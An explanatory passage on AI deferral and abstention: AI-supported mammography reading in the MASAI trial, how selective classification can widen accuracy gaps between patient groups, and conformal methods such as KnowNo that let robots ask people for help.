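The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading in actual screening of about 106,000 women (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI system sorted exams into those for one radiologist and those for two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Because a person still read every scan, the trial tested how to allocate radiologists' effort, not whether a model can safely decide some cases alone, as in CoDoC or the Dutch scheme.

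| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rates reported in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

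Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Many of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and these figures can't be used to tell which cancers are which.

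Because the trial was randomized, the difference in sensitivity can be attributed to the AI-supported arrangement as a whole. The trial can't show whether a different cut-off for a second reading would have worked better. It also can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting, because the radiologists also had the AI system's help in detecting cancers. A trial comparing interval cancer rates under two cut-offs would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000.

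Retrospective studies can compare every possible threshold on the same scans, because each scan already has a score and a human reading. They are a sensible way to choose a threshold for a trial, but they can't show how radiologists will respond to that threshold.

Observational data from a working system reflect how people respond to the system. However, they usually include human readings only for deferred cases, so they don't show how people would have done on the rest. New equipment or a change in patients could also explain any improvement after a hospital introduces the system. The hospital could learn more by reversing the system's decision on whether to defer for a small random sample of cases near the threshold, provided that this is safe.

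### Wider gaps between groups of patients

A threshold that improves average accuracy can still harm some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested softmax response on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifier abstained more, but accuracy for the group that started lowest usually rose little or fell.

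In one dataset, the task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Here confidence is on a scale that starts at 0 for a two-class prediction of 50%. A threshold of τ rejects every input with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy on the rest is

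share above τ ÷ (share above τ + share below −τ)

Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy on answered inputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

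If 90% of inputs come from the top group and 5% from each of the others, rejecting the doubtful predictions raises overall accuracy from 81% to 93%. But it lowers accuracy in the bottom group, where most of the confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below. The bottom group behaves like the worst group in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. The middle group is closer to MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When the classifier answered half of all MultiNLI inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

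These figures leave out the people who handle the rejected inputs. If those people are 90% accurate in every group, the final accuracy in the example is 93% for the top group and 71% for the bottom one. The overall gap shrinks from 44 points to 22, although it widens among the inputs the classifier answers. If nobody handles the rejected inputs, or if people also do worse on the bottom group, the overall gap may not shrink.

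A stricter threshold for the worst group would not help, because accuracy on the inputs still answered would fall further. Jones and colleagues instead tested training with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. Accuracy was then more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstention improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets. This method requires group labels for the training data, which developers often lack. When a patient's group is available to the system, it could also hand every case from a badly served group to a person.

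### Robots that ask for help

A robot can ask a person for help in the middle of a task. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot with the instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
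2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which is related to the conformal risk control described earlier. With 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold at the 60th-lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option. The correct option is then in the set for at least 85% of new scenarios on average. Ren and colleagues lower the threshold slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration samples that could be drawn. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct action at any step.

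The study compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a set level. That level was adjusted so that both methods chose the right plan equally often in simulation. One test took place in an office kitchen, and in another a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help requested |
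|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | never |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan, which were 85% in the kitchen and 75% in the sorting test. Completion rates were lower because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also assumes that the person always chooses correctly, which the experiments with clinicians and camera photographs call into question.

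The target applies to all tasks, including those where the robot gets help, so it does not cap selective risk. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in a third of the tasks. If all the permitted failures (15% of all tasks) were among these, it would choose wrongly in 45% of them.

KnowNo's rule for asking also differs from a threshold on total uncertainty. Suppose the probability threshold is 0.2:

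| Option probabilities | Total uncertainty | Options kept | Robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | ask |
| 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.50 | 1 | act |

If asking has a fixed penalty between 0.25 and 0.50 and always leads to the right action, Chow's rule makes the opposite decision in both cases. KnowNo aims to minimize the average number of options. Ren and colleagues leave minimizing the number of requests for help to future work.

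*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces requests for help by training the language model itself. Its loss adds a penalty when the prediction set contains both the correct action and the strongest wrong one. When the correct action is missing from the set, the ordinary training loss trains the model to give it a higher probability. In the paper's tests, robots asked for help less often than with ordinary fine-tuning.

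*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system samples several movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose among descriptions of those outcomes and "none of the above". If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a clearer instruction wouldn't help, so the robot asks the person to correct its movements and uses the correction for further training.
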